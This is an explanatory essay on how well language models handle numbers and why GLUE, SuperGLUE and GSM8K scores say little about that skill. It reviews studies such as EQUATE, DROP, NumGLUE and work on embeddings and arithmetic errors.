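# Basic Numeracy: What GLUE, SuperGLUE and GSM8K Leave Untested

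## Basic numeracy and what a benchmark score measures

Basic numeracy is the ability to read a number, find it in a text, compare it with another, judge its size and calculate with it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need it whenever they work from a price list, a lab report or a table of results. Researchers have long compared these models by their scores on a few well-known tests that were designed to measure other abilities. GLUE and its harder successor SuperGLUE test understanding of English sentences, and GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems.

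A model can work out how to solve a word problem and still get the answer wrong because it mishandles the numbers. In one GSM8K problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, each class has 15 students, and each student pays $15. The model must find how much she makes in a week. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) kept the wording but enlarged the numbers, so that Judy teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday. The method is still to add five times the weekday figure to the Saturday figure, then multiply by the number of students per class and the fee. A model that writes this out correctly can still multiply badly or miscopy a number from the question, turning 1,337,042 into 13,337,042.

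To separate such slips from faults in the plan, Shrestha and colleagues had a second model rewrite each wrong solution as a short computer program with the same steps, correcting any miscopied numbers. If the program produced the right answer, the plan was sound. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a wrong answer despite a sound plan on 0.5% of problems when the new numbers had as many digits as the old ones, and on 38.6% when they ran into the millions. Faulty plans rose only from 13.5% to 17.3%. The newer o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, made such slips on at most 2% of problems at any number size.

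### Benchmarks, tokens and ways of answering

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers share to compare models. Each question, together with its correct answer, is an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds to this definition that the questions and the scoring rule stand for some task or set of abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, lists GSM8K's ability as multi-step mathematical reasoning and its scoring rule as exact match. Exact match gives no partial credit, so if a model answers $7,424 to Judy's original problem, where the correct answer is $7,425, it scores the same as a model that writes nonsense.

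Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at about four characters. A long number usually takes several tokens, and different models split it differently. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), the software for OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, with any remainder at the end, while the software for Google's Gemma 3 makes every digit a separate token. Under the GPT-5 scheme, 1337042 becomes 133, 704 and 2, and 13337042 becomes 133, 370 and 42. Both numbers begin with the token 133, which stands for 1.33 million in the first and 13.3 million in the second, depending on how many digits follow it.

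How the model answers matters as much as how it reads. In direct answering, the model responds without writing intermediate steps or using tools such as a calculator. A reasoning model is trained to write out steps first, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "chains of thought". The report illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended it. A reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line before settling on a coffee bean. In arithmetic, the written steps can serve as scratch paper, holding a carried digit or a partial product until the model uses it.

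The same model can often either answer directly or work through steps first. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, describes an effort setting that ranges from "none" to "xhigh", depending on the model. The steps are hidden from the user, so a model told to write only the answer may still work through them first. A score on a number task therefore means little unless one knows which setting was used.

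### What basic numeracy includes

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, defined numeracy as the ability to understand and work with numbers. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, use nearly the same words. Read generously, either definition could take in most of mathematics. Basic numeracy is narrower. It leaves out mathematical reasoning, the work of deciding which steps will solve a problem, and keeps the handling of numbers that each step requires. Its main component skills are these:

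- **Recognising a number:** seeing that the string "effV2x98o7Lo" contains three numbers, 2, 98 and 7.
- **Retrieving it:** finding the date on which a share price first reached 61.76 yuan in a long table.
- **Comparing:** telling that 580 is larger than 570.
- **Judging magnitude:** knowing that 5.7 × 10² is a little under 600, although none of its digits looks like it.
- **Seeing that two forms are equal:** treating 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as one value.
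- **Calculating:** working out that 8/7 + 3/5 is 61/35.

The string and the share price come from NumericBench, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built to test such skills and describe in *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*. The fraction sum comes from *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which compares the models to a careless student who knows the method but gets the answer wrong.

The line between reasoning and numeracy is partly a matter of convention. *MathDebugger* (2025), which concerns errors in mathematical training data, offers a workable rule: an error is one of logic if the first equation is wrong, and one of computation if the equation is right but the arithmetic or the substitution of numbers is wrong. By this rule, multiplying Judy's weekday classes by seven is a reasoning error, and getting 5 × 3,124,213 wrong is a numeracy error. Other cases are harder to classify.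 Li and colleagues count predicting the next number in a sequence among their "fundamental" abilities, but the hard part is finding the pattern, which makes it a reasoning task. Adding two fractions requires a common denominator, and a model that has never learned the method has a different problem from one that multiplies incorrectly. Units also complicate comparisons of magnitude. As Yuchi and colleagues point out, 5 miles is more than 50 metres, although 5 is less than 50.

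*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) divides the skills differently, into mapping a numeral (the written sign) to its value and carrying out a procedure on it. Ni calls the mapping "representational grounding". A model has it if its internal representation of numerals preserves their order and size, and treats 0.5, 1/2, 5 × 10⁻¹ and 50% as the same quantity. "Procedural grounding" is the correct execution of arithmetic, including on numbers longer than any in the model's training data. A model could have either skill without the other, so it might treat 1/2 and 50% as equal but fail to add, or add digit by digit without representing how large the sum is.

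The word "grounding" comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols can acquire meaning in a system that connects them only to other symbols. Ni's division draws on the work of the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who argues that people have both an approximate sense of quantity and an exact system for working with symbols. The scheme is one author's. In Ni's own tests, models did better on the mapping tasks than on the procedures, but that result depends on how Ni sorted the tasks, and some of the sorting is debatable. For instance, Ni counts retrieval from a long table as mapping, though a model could represent 61.76 perfectly and still retrieve the wrong row. The scheme is still useful for asking whether a model failed at reading a number or at working with it.

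### Coverage and isolation

A benchmark can fall short as a test of numeracy by lacking coverage or isolation. It covers a skill if it contains items that a model without the skill would fail. It isolates the skill if a wrong answer can be traced to that skill alone. Much of the advice in Bean and colleagues comes down to the same two requirements: items should represent the whole range of the task, and unrelated difficulties should not affect the result.

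An invented test item asks why a museum closed, based on this passage: "The museum bought 398 paintings in 1987 and 412 in 1988, and closed a year later because its roof leaked." Answering requires none of the numbers. Changing 398 to 7 or 60,000 would not change the right answer, so a model that could not read digits would still pass. The item therefore has no coverage of numeracy. It also fails on isolation, because a wrong answer would reflect the model's reading rather than its numeracy.

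Another item on the same passage asks in which year the museum bought more paintings. Here the answer depends on the numbers, since changing 412 to 350 would reverse it. The item covers comparison, though imperfectly, because a model that cannot compare still has an even chance of guessing the year. It also isolates comparison poorly, because a model that wrongly answers "1987" may have misjudged 398 against 412, attached the 412 to the wrong year, or misread "more". Two companion items would help distinguish these errors, one asking which of 398 and 412 is larger and the other asking how many paintings the museum bought in 1987. Bean and colleagues recommend testing subsidiary skills separately in this way before drawing a conclusion from the combined task.

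A benchmark's coverage also depends on its questions as a set. When Yuchi and colleagues asked which of two numbers was larger, two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, named the second number almost every time, whatever the values, and scored about 50%. On a benchmark that always put the larger number second, as the museum passage does, they would have scored nearly 100%. The range of the numbers matters too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American competition whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because contestants have no calculators. Success there does not predict success with larger numbers.

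### The argument against the well-known benchmarks

The complaint that GLUE, SuperGLUE and GSM8K neglect numeracy, which Li and colleagues make outright, is one part of a longer argument:

1. The well-known benchmarks have few items that both require number skills and isolate them.
2. Scores on these benchmarks do not predict number skills well.
3. People read the scores as signs of general competence.
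4. So people misjudge what the models can do with numbers.

The conclusion rests on premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 gives a reason to suspect premise 2 but does not prove it, because a test can predict a skill it does not test. If the models that read best also calculate best, reading scores will predict arithmetic performance fairly well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes two conditions from psychological measurement. Tests of one ability should correlate with each other across models, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of unrelated abilities. If scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated no more strongly with scores on the much harder FrontierMath than with scores on a geography quiz, one could not say that either math test measured mathematics in particular. Supporting premise 2 therefore requires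 scores from the same models on both reading and arithmetic tests.

Bie and colleagues contrast the medals AI systems have won at international mathematics competitions with the errors other models make in addition. They tested 2025 models, including GPT-5, and found that the models became less accurate at adding two numbers as the numbers grew longer. Most made errors at 20 digits. The medals and the errors come from different systems, so the contrast does not compare two scores of the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the 2025 gold-medal systems as specialised for mathematics, and one of them was an unreleased experiment. The models in the addition test were general ones that had been available to consumers.

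Premise 3 is about readers, and the record on GLUE is fairly clear. Raji and colleagues describe how GLUE became a marker of progress for the whole field of language processing, a role they think no finite set of tasks can support. *On General Language Understanding* (2023) noted that once a model had passed the estimated human score on SuperGLUE, either machines had achieved general language understanding or the benchmark had failed to capture its breadth. The paper reports a consensus for the second explanation. By then, specialists at least had stopped taking the score at face value, so premise 3 is stronger as a claim about the years when the benchmark was new.

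Premise 1 is about the benchmark questions, so anyone can check it by reading them, without running a model. It doesn't show that models are bad with numbers, just as holding a driving test only by day doesn't show that the candidates drive badly at night. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which generates new versions of GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers, keeps the numbers close to their original range because it treats arithmetic as much less important than logical reasoning.

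Direct tests have also found number skills where there was little reason to expect them. Wallace and colleagues examined word embeddings, the lists of values a model uses to represent each word, at a time when most systems treated "73" as just another word. Two standard sets of embeddings, GloVe and word2vec, accurately encoded the size of numbers up to 1,000.

A model that fails a direct test may still have part of the skill. Yuchi and colleagues gave seven small models pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580 and asked which was larger. The models answered correctly 50 to 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states picked the larger number in more than 90% of cases. This shows that the information was present, not that the models used it. But further training on the task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

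## Numbers in GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English reading tasks that appeared in 2018. Most language systems of the time did only one job, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, wanted a benchmark that favoured models able to carry knowledge from one task to another. They assembled it from existing datasets that other researchers already considered hard, and looked for variety in genre, size and difficulty. Handling numbers was not one of the aims, and Li and colleagues, who divide benchmarks into semantic and mathematical ones, class both GLUE and SuperGLUE as semantic.

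Four of the tasks use natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Some tasks merge the last two labels into "does not follow".

| GLUE task | What the model sees | What it answers | Can a number decide an item? |
|---|---|---|---|
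| CoLA | A sentence from writing on linguistics | Grammatical or not | Hardly: "three dog" is wrong, but so is "nine dog" |
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative | Rarely |
| MRPC | Two sentences from news reports | Same meaning or not | Yes |
| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | Same meaning or not | Yes |
| STS-B | Two sentences, such as headlines or captions | A similarity score from 1 to 5 | Yes |
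| MNLI | A premise and a hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Yes |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Whether the sentence contains the answer | Hardly |
| RTE | A premise and a hypothesis | Follows or does not follow | Yes |
| WNLI | A sentence with a pronoun, and a copy with a noun in its place | Whether the copy follows | Rarely |

In five of the nine tasks, the right answer can depend on the value of a number. For example, two sentences about a company cutting jobs may differ in meaning only because one gives the figure as 200 and the other as 2,000. In QNLI, a "how many" question calls for a sentence with a count in it, but the value of the count doesn't matter, so a sentence with 12 answers it as well as a sentence with 50. In STS-B, the model produces a number, but only to rate how similar two sentences are.

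How often numbers decide an item is harder to establish. The best evidence concerns RTE, which combines items from a series of annual competitions. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) cites a count from one of those competitions, where numeric mismatches made up 8.8% of the contradictory pairs. It also cites an error analysis that attributed 4% of the mistakes of leading NLI models to numerical reasoning. The figures in an item may not affect its answer. In one pair from the competitions, the premise has the drug company Teva generating sales of about $7 billion a year after a deal closes, and the hypothesis has Teva earning $7 billion a year. The figures agree, and the difficulty is in deciding whether future sales are the same as earnings.

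Numerical errors have little effect on the overall GLUE score. The GLUE website averages a model's results over the nine tasks with equal weight, so the 146 test items of WNLI count as much as the 391,000 of QQP. If 5% of RTE items depend on a number, a model that guesses on those items and gets everything else right would miss half of them. This would lower its RTE score by 2.5 points and its overall GLUE score by less than 0.3 points.

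### SuperGLUE

By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for people. The benchmark had become saturated within about a year. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with SuperGLUE, a harder benchmark of eight tasks. They invited proposals, received about 30, and kept tasks that existing systems could not solve but most college-educated English speakers could. They also required public training data and a reliable automatic score, but had no criterion concerning numbers.

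| SuperGLUE task | What the model sees | What it answers | Can a number decide an item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | A Wikipedia passage and a question from a Google user | Yes or no | Yes |
| CB | A short text and a claim from one of its clauses | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Rarely: the label depends on how far the speaker stands behind the claim |
| COPA | A statement and two possible causes or effects | The more plausible one | Rarely |
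| MultiRC | A paragraph, a question and several candidate answers | True or false for each answer | Yes |
| ReCoRD | A news article and a sentence with a name missing | The missing name | Rarely |
| RTE | A premise and a hypothesis, as in GLUE | Follows or does not follow | Yes |
| WiC | Two sentences that share a word | Same sense of the word or not | No |
| WSC | A sentence with a pronoun and a noun marked | Whether the pronoun refers to the noun | Rarely |

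The SuperGLUE paper gives one example for each task. Four of the eight contain numbers, but only one comes close to depending on them. The RTE example gives Dana Reeve's age at death, 44, and the model has to judge whether her husband Christopher had an accident. In the ReCoRD example, 97 percent of voters in Puerto Rico favour statehood, but the model has to supply a name.

The exception is a MultiRC story about Susan, who wants to invite her five friends to her birthday party. The first is ill, the second is going out of town, and so on, but on the day "all five friends showed up". The question is whether the sick friend recovered. The count matters because if only four had come, the sick friend might have been the one who stayed away. However, a model can ignore "five" and still get the answer from "all".

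Some BoolQ items involve numbers more directly. In one example that Wang and colleagues showed to human annotators, the question is whether the TV series *Criminal Minds* will have a 13th season. The passage says that the network ordered the "thirteenth" season. A careful reader has to recognize that the two forms are equal, but someone who matched only the title and the word "season" could also answer yes. A question about the number of episodes, which the passage gives as 22, would have been a stricter test. In another example, the question is whether vaping is illegal for people under 18. The passage says that sales to "minors" are banned but gives no age, so the reader has to know the age at which people stop being minors.

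Like GLUE's, SuperGLUE's headline score is a plain average, now over eight tasks. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they saw no fair way to rank their importance. Raji and colleagues point out that both benchmarks' mixes of tasks were presented as general-purpose evaluations of language understanding.

### The diagnostic set

GLUE covers numbers outside its nine tasks, in a hand-written diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI examples. In the GLUE paper, Wang and colleagues describe taking sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and editing each into a pair that showed a chosen feature of language, such as double negation. They labelled every pair twice, with each sentence serving once as the premise.

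One of the features is "Intervals/Numbers", which the appendix defines as mathematical reasoning, or entailments that rest on numbers. In the appendix's example, a speaker who has had more than two drinks must have had more than one, but the reverse does not hold because someone who has had more than one drink may have had exactly two. Judging both directions correctly requires knowing that 2 is larger than 1 and that "more than" a number implies "more than" any smaller number.

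The category is small, but its exact size is unclear. It is one of 12 subcategories under Logic, and the appendix gives only a total for Logic, 364 examples. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) give the same figure in a survey of such diagnostic sets and list 1,104 examples for the whole set, so number items make up at most a third of it and probably far less.

None of these examples counts toward the headline score. Wang and colleagues offered the set for analysing errors and comparing models, and stated that it was not a benchmark. Teams that submitted a model to GLUE had to include its answers to the diagnostic examples, and the website showed results by category, so readers could find a score for numbers there. The paper reports separate scores for six subcategories, but not for Intervals/Numbers. Its best model scored 23 on Logic as a whole, on a scale where guessing gives about 0 and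 perfect answers give 100. Human annotators averaged 80 on a sample of the full diagnostic set.

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set and again left it out of the average. AL Jallad and colleagues argue that designers learn little about a model's particular weaknesses from a high score on a language benchmark, and that diagnostic sets exist for this reason.

### EQUATE and the NLI models of 2019

Ravichander and colleagues built EQUATE to find out whether models that did well at NLI could also reason about quantities. Three of its five tests use sentences from the RTE competitions, CNN news and the economics forum on Reddit. A program generated the other two from word problems, so that the answers would depend more on the numbers.

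The table gives each test's size, an example, and accuracy in percent. "Most common label" is the accuracy a program gets by always giving the most frequent answer. GPT and BERT were leading language models from OpenAI and Google at the time, and Q-REAS is a program that Ravichander and colleagues wrote for comparison.

| Test | Pairs | Example | Commonest label | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
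| RTE-Quant | 166 | Do sales of $7 billion mean earnings of $7 billion? | 57.8 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| NewsNLI | 968 | Are suspects aged 16 and 17 "two teen suspects"? | 50.7 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| RedditNLI | 250 | Does owning "more than rest" mean owning more than half? | 58.4 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Stress test | 7,500 | If 100 men build a road, do fewer than 700 build it? | 33.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
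| AwpNLI | 722 | Of 6,048 black or white lambs, 193 are white. Are 5,855 black? | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 71.5 |

Ravichander and colleagues tested nine published models, from simple word-matching systems to GPT and BERT. Averaged over the five tests, five of the nine models did worse than always guessing the most common label, and the mean for all nine was about 0.7 points below that baseline. GPT did best, at 5.8 points above the baseline, but most of that lead came from the news sentences, and it did no better than chance on the lamb problems.

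Q-REAS is a rule-based system that first picks out each quantity with its unit and turns phrases such as "fewer than 10 apples" into ranges. Next it sets aside quantities that it should not compare, such as four policemen and seven soldiers. It then searches for an equation that would justify the figure in the hypothesis. It can build 3 − 1 = 2 from "I had 3 apples but gave one to my brother" and so accept "I have two apples". It scored 24.2 points higher than GPT on the two synthetic tests and 8.1 points lower on the three natural ones. It had trouble where the words mattered more than the figures. For instance, it could wrongly match two people injured in an attack with the two people who carried it out.

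This is good evidence that a system can be good at NLI without being good with numbers, and vice versa. The nine models all learned from MNLI, one of GLUE's tasks, and matched their published accuracy on it, but they failed at subtraction word problems. Q-REAS could solve such problems, but on ordinary prose it scored barely higher than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

Word problems read unlike anything in MNLI, so the models may have failed because of the style rather than the arithmetic. Ravichander and colleagues ran another experiment that addresses this possibility. They took news pairs in which the hypothesis followed from the premise and changed only a figure in the hypothesis, for example by raising a death toll from 79 to 80. GPT's accuracy fell from 72.0% on the original sentences to 51.2% on 218 altered pairs, while that of Q-REAS rose from 75.4% to 98.1%.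 GPT did respond to some of the changes, since in 42.7% of its errors it switched from "entailment" to "neutral", when the expected answer was "contradiction".

The EQUATE results show that, in the years when researchers relied on GLUE most, a model could score well on one of its main tasks and still fail almost completely at simple arithmetic. They are not evidence of how a 2026 model handles a death toll, because GPT and BERT date from 2018 and are tiny by current standards.

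### Three number skills in 2025

A later benchmark puts the same question to newer models and separates the skills more cleanly. In Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, the test material comes to more than 28,000 sentence pairs, 18,243 of them in the main set. Most pairs differ from a neighbour by only a word or a number, and they cover three skills:

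- **Arithmetic:** Sam has 9 dimes and gets 7 more, so "Sam has 16 dimes now" follows. If his father gives him "more dimes" without saying how many, the right answer is "neutral".
- **Comparison:** someone who walked 20 m walked less than 80 m, and Willy with 1,400 crayons has more than Lucy with 290.
- **Normalisation:** 16 shirts are sixteen shirts, and 40 mm is 4 cm, but 285 kilograms is not 285 grams.

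Mahendra and colleagues tested 49 openly available models of three kinds: small BERT-style models with extra training on NLI data, general large language models, and large models with special training in mathematics. The best accuracy in each group, in percent, was as follows.

| Skill | Commonest label | Small NLI models | General large models | Mathematics models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42.3 | 45.1 (DeBERTa-v3) | 65.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 61.9 (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |
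| Comparison with "more than" or "less than" | 40.8 | 68.9 (DeBERTa-v3) | 66.7 (Flan-T5-XXL) | 63.1 (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |
| Comparison of two stated amounts | 50.0 | 79.5 (DeBERTa-v3) | 80.1 (Flan-T5-XXL) | 72.9 (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |
| Digits and words | 50.1 | 97.3 (DeBERTa-v3) | 96.2 (DeepSeek LLM 7B) | 96.5 (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |
| Units | 50.0 | 90.6 (ALBERT) | 87.6 (InternLM2 7B) | 85.1 (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) |

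The large models had a clear advantage only in arithmetic, where the best small NLI model scored less than three points above what always guessing the most common label would score. The gap that EQUATE exposed therefore remained for models of that type. In the other two skills, the small models did about as well as the large ones or better. No model with special training in mathematics came first in any row. NLI training evidently leaves out only some number skills, since models with that training could match 16 to "sixteen" almost perfectly and still fail to add 9 and 7.

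The arithmetic scores need careful interpretation because many of the errors may have little to do with arithmetic. Most models were poor at recognising neutral cases, and two of the mathematics models identified none on items with "more than" or "less than". A model that correctly adds 9 and 7 but says that Sam has 16 dimes, when his father gave him an unknown number, has drawn an unsupported conclusion rather than added incorrectly. Some labels are also disputable. Mahendra and colleagues treat "Charles traveled for 2 hours" as contradicting a journey of three hours, though one could argue that anyone who travels for three hours has also travelled for two.

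The study's large models had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. They answered without worked examples or a prompt to write out their steps. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how larger commercial systems or reasoning models would perform.

### Search engines and the 2% problem

Benchmarks for text embedding models have a similar gap. These models turn a sentence into a long list of values so that a search program can find passages close in meaning to a question, and they often determine which documents a chatbot reads. "Company X's market share grew by 2%" and the same sentence with 20% should get different values, since an investor would act on them differently. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 widely used embedding models and found that they generally struggled to distinguish such sentences.

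The test has 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company. One answer gives an investor called Alice a 20% stake, and the other gives her 5%. A model passes if it places the question closer to the 20% answer. The 13 models averaged 54% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Models adapted from large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. Average accuracy also varied with the format of the number, from 62% for values such as 0.8 to 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

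Deng and colleagues trace the problem partly to how researchers train and test these models. A standard benchmark, MTEB, includes tasks such as sorting research abstracts into physics and computer science, which a model can do from the topic words, almost without using the numbers. They found that even a version of MTEB for finance did not test fine numerical differences.

An embedding that scores low on this test may still encode the number's size. The test measures only which of two answers lies nearer to the question, and nearness is a crude way to express "over 15%". Wallace and colleagues found that older word embeddings did encode the size of numbers. But a search program that ranks documents by nearness cannot use information that does not affect the distance.

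### Were there not number tests all along?

Other datasets from the GLUE period besides EQUATE also tested numerical reasoning. The largest was *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which came out shortly before SuperGLUE. It contains 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, chosen with a preference for history articles and reports of American football games because these contain many numbers. In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% called for subtraction, 18.2% for comparison, 16.5% for counting and 11.7% for addition. For one question, the reader must work out how much more a painting sold for than its high estimate, given a price of $16.3 million and an estimate of $12 million. The existing system that Dua and colleagues used to screen out easy questions answered "$16.3 million" instead of $4.3 million.

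DROP gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, but no credit if the number is wrong. On that measure the best existing system reached 32.7%, a new model with some built-in arithmetic reached 47.0%, and human experts reached 96.4%.

DROP covers several number skills well but is less good at isolating them. Dua and colleagues designed it to test how well a system understands a paragraph, and used simple arithmetic to force close reading. A system could give the wrong answer "$16.3 million" because it cannot subtract, or because it failed to detect that the question asked for a difference.

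*NumGLUE* (Mishra, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) is a whole suite modelled on GLUE, with eight tasks, about 100,000 questions and an overall score that weights the tasks equally. Every task requires simple arithmetic or a comparison. Some also need outside knowledge, for example to work out how many faces 10 dice have. Others restate a familiar kind of problem in a new form. Given that John has 5 apples and gives 3 to Peter, the model must say how many John has left, fill in a blank, or judge whether "John has 2 apples now" follows. Models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to such variants. The best system scored 46.4 points below people. Much of the material came from earlier datasets, with two of the eight tasks taken from DROP and one from EQUATE.

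These tests show that some researchers were checking how models handle numbers, but none of them counts toward a GLUE or SuperGLUE score. Ravichander and colleagues hoped that anyone who reported results on an NLI dataset would also report results on EQUATE, but a team could top either leaderboard without running its model on EQUATE or DROP.

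## How much arithmetic GSM8K requires

A model can ignore the numbers in most GLUE and SuperGLUE items and still answer correctly. In GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, every answer is a number that the model has to work out. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the dataset, which has about 8,500 word problems, 1,319 for testing and the rest for training.

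GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, mostly simple addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. Some also need everyday knowledge, such as the number of days in a week. Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write the problems and checked for similar ones, so that a model could not succeed by relying on a few familiar patterns. They built GSM8K to test mathematical reasoning, with arithmetic as a by-product, and they think the main difficulty is interpreting the question and finding the steps.

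The model writes out a solution in words, but only the final number is scored, so a faulty method that happens to reach the right number gets full credit. Writing out the steps still affects the score, which fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly.

### The calculator in the original test

The models of 2021 often made arithmetic mistakes, so Cobbe and colleagues gave them a calculator that relied on annotations in the training solutions. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) reproduces one of these annotations, shown here in double angle brackets: "Natalia sold `48/2 = <<48/2=24>>24` clips in May." A program, not the people who wrote the solutions, added the annotations with help from a language model, but missed some lines.

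During training, the annotations were ordinary text, and the model learned to write them as it learned to write everything else. During testing, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model writes the start of an annotation, such as `<<48/2=`.
2. Software recognises the expression and evaluates it.
3. The software inserts 24, overriding whatever the model would have written.
4. The model continues from there and copies 24 into its sentence.

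The scores in the 2021 paper therefore don't measure most of the arithmetic, by design. The model still had to choose the operation, pick the right numbers and write the annotation correctly. In one sample problem, Jeff and Brad split $100, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The largest model correctly reached 5x = 100, but wrote `<<25=25>>`. It had done the division itself, incorrectly, and passed only the result to the calculator. It gave Jeff's share as $100 instead of $80.

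In another sample, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, at $500 per 100 books. The smaller model divided 27,000 by 500, and the calculator returned 54. The model then made a mistake that no calculator can prevent: it treated the result as 54 books instead of 54 lots of 100, and gave each school 18 books instead of 1,800.

The procedure that later became common shows the model eight worked examples and has it write both the steps and the results without a calculator. Scores from 2021 and 2024 therefore measure different things, since only the later ones depend on the model's own arithmetic.

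### Natalia's clips

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. The solution alternates between reasoning and calculation.

| Step | Kind of step | A possible mistake | Answer after that mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take "half as many" to mean April's figure divided by 2 | Reasoning | Doubling instead of halving | 144 |
| 48 / 2 = 24 | Calculation | Getting 26 | 74 |
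| Take "altogether" to mean both months added together | Reasoning | Stopping at May's figure | 24 |
| 48 + 24 = 72 | Calculation | Forgetting to carry the 1 | 62 |

The item requires modest number skills. The model has to copy 48, treat "half" as division by 2, halve an even number and add two two-digit numbers. It does not have to compare numbers, convert units, handle decimals or pick the right figure from many. In the terms used earlier, the item covers some small-number arithmetic but does not isolate it.

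A wrong answer often gives a clue to the mistake, as the last column shows. Exact match discards the clue.

*Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (Gangwar, Bhat and Kani, 2025) includes an example of a model that planned a solution correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. In the problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken sausages. FlanT5-Large, a small model, chose the right steps but wrote that 6 + 38 is 42 and that 38 + 42 is 74. The correct total is 82.

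### What a score implies

A simple formula shows how far a score can separate planning from arithmetic:

score = s × p^k

Here s is the chance that the model sets the problem up correctly, p is the chance that it gets any one calculation right, and k is the number of calculations. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, also split solving a word problem into translating the text into operations and carrying them out, and they also multiply the chances of getting each calculation right.

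If each problem needs four calculations and a model scores 95%, p⁴ must be at least 0.95, because s cannot be more than 1. So p must be at least 0.987, which means the model makes at most about 13 mistakes per 1,000 calculations. A high score on GSM8K is therefore good evidence of accurate arithmetic on the numbers in its problems.

A low score is much less informative. A model that scores 60% might calculate perfectly but set up only 60% of the problems correctly. It might also set up every problem correctly and get 88% of its calculations right, because 0.88⁴ is about 0.60. Combinations in between are possible too, such as setting up 80% of the problems correctly and getting 93% of the calculations right.

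The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that every calculation has the same chance of being right, whether or not the plan was sound. Real mistakes cluster, because some problems have harder numbers than others, but this weakens the conclusion about high scores only a little. If a model solves 95% of the problems, at most 5% can contain a wrong calculation that spoiled the answer. Even if all four calculations in each of those were wrong, the model would still have got 95% of its calculations right.

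The formula also assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong. A reasoning model may correct some of its errors, and p then describes the results after correction rather than the first attempts.

Additional measurements can separate s from p. Shrestha and colleagues did this by rerunning wrong solutions as programs, as described earlier. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, solved 59 of 100 original GSM8K problems correctly, had a faulty plan in 29, and got a wrong result despite a sound plan in 12. That makes s 0.71 and, with four calculations per problem, p about 0.95. Planning was the larger weakness, which could not have been determined from the 59% score alone.

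*GSM-Symbolic* measured p more directly for Google's Gemma 2 9B. It extracted every equation from the model's GSM8K solutions and found that the two sides were equal in 98.9% of them. With four calculations per problem, an error rate of 1.1% would lower the model's score by a little over 4 points. The model scored 85.3%, so most of the roughly 15 points it lost must have come from faulty plans.

Arithmetic matters more in weaker models. Gangwar and colleagues trained several small, old models on 1.3 million plain arithmetic exercises before training them on GSM8K. They measured p by giving a model the correct solution up to an annotation and having it fill in the result. The exercises improved this accuracy by 11.7% on average. They also raised FlanT5-Large's GSM8K score from 12.9% to 17.1%. When the model was trained on more worked solutions, the exercises raised its score from 22.4% to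 27.7%.

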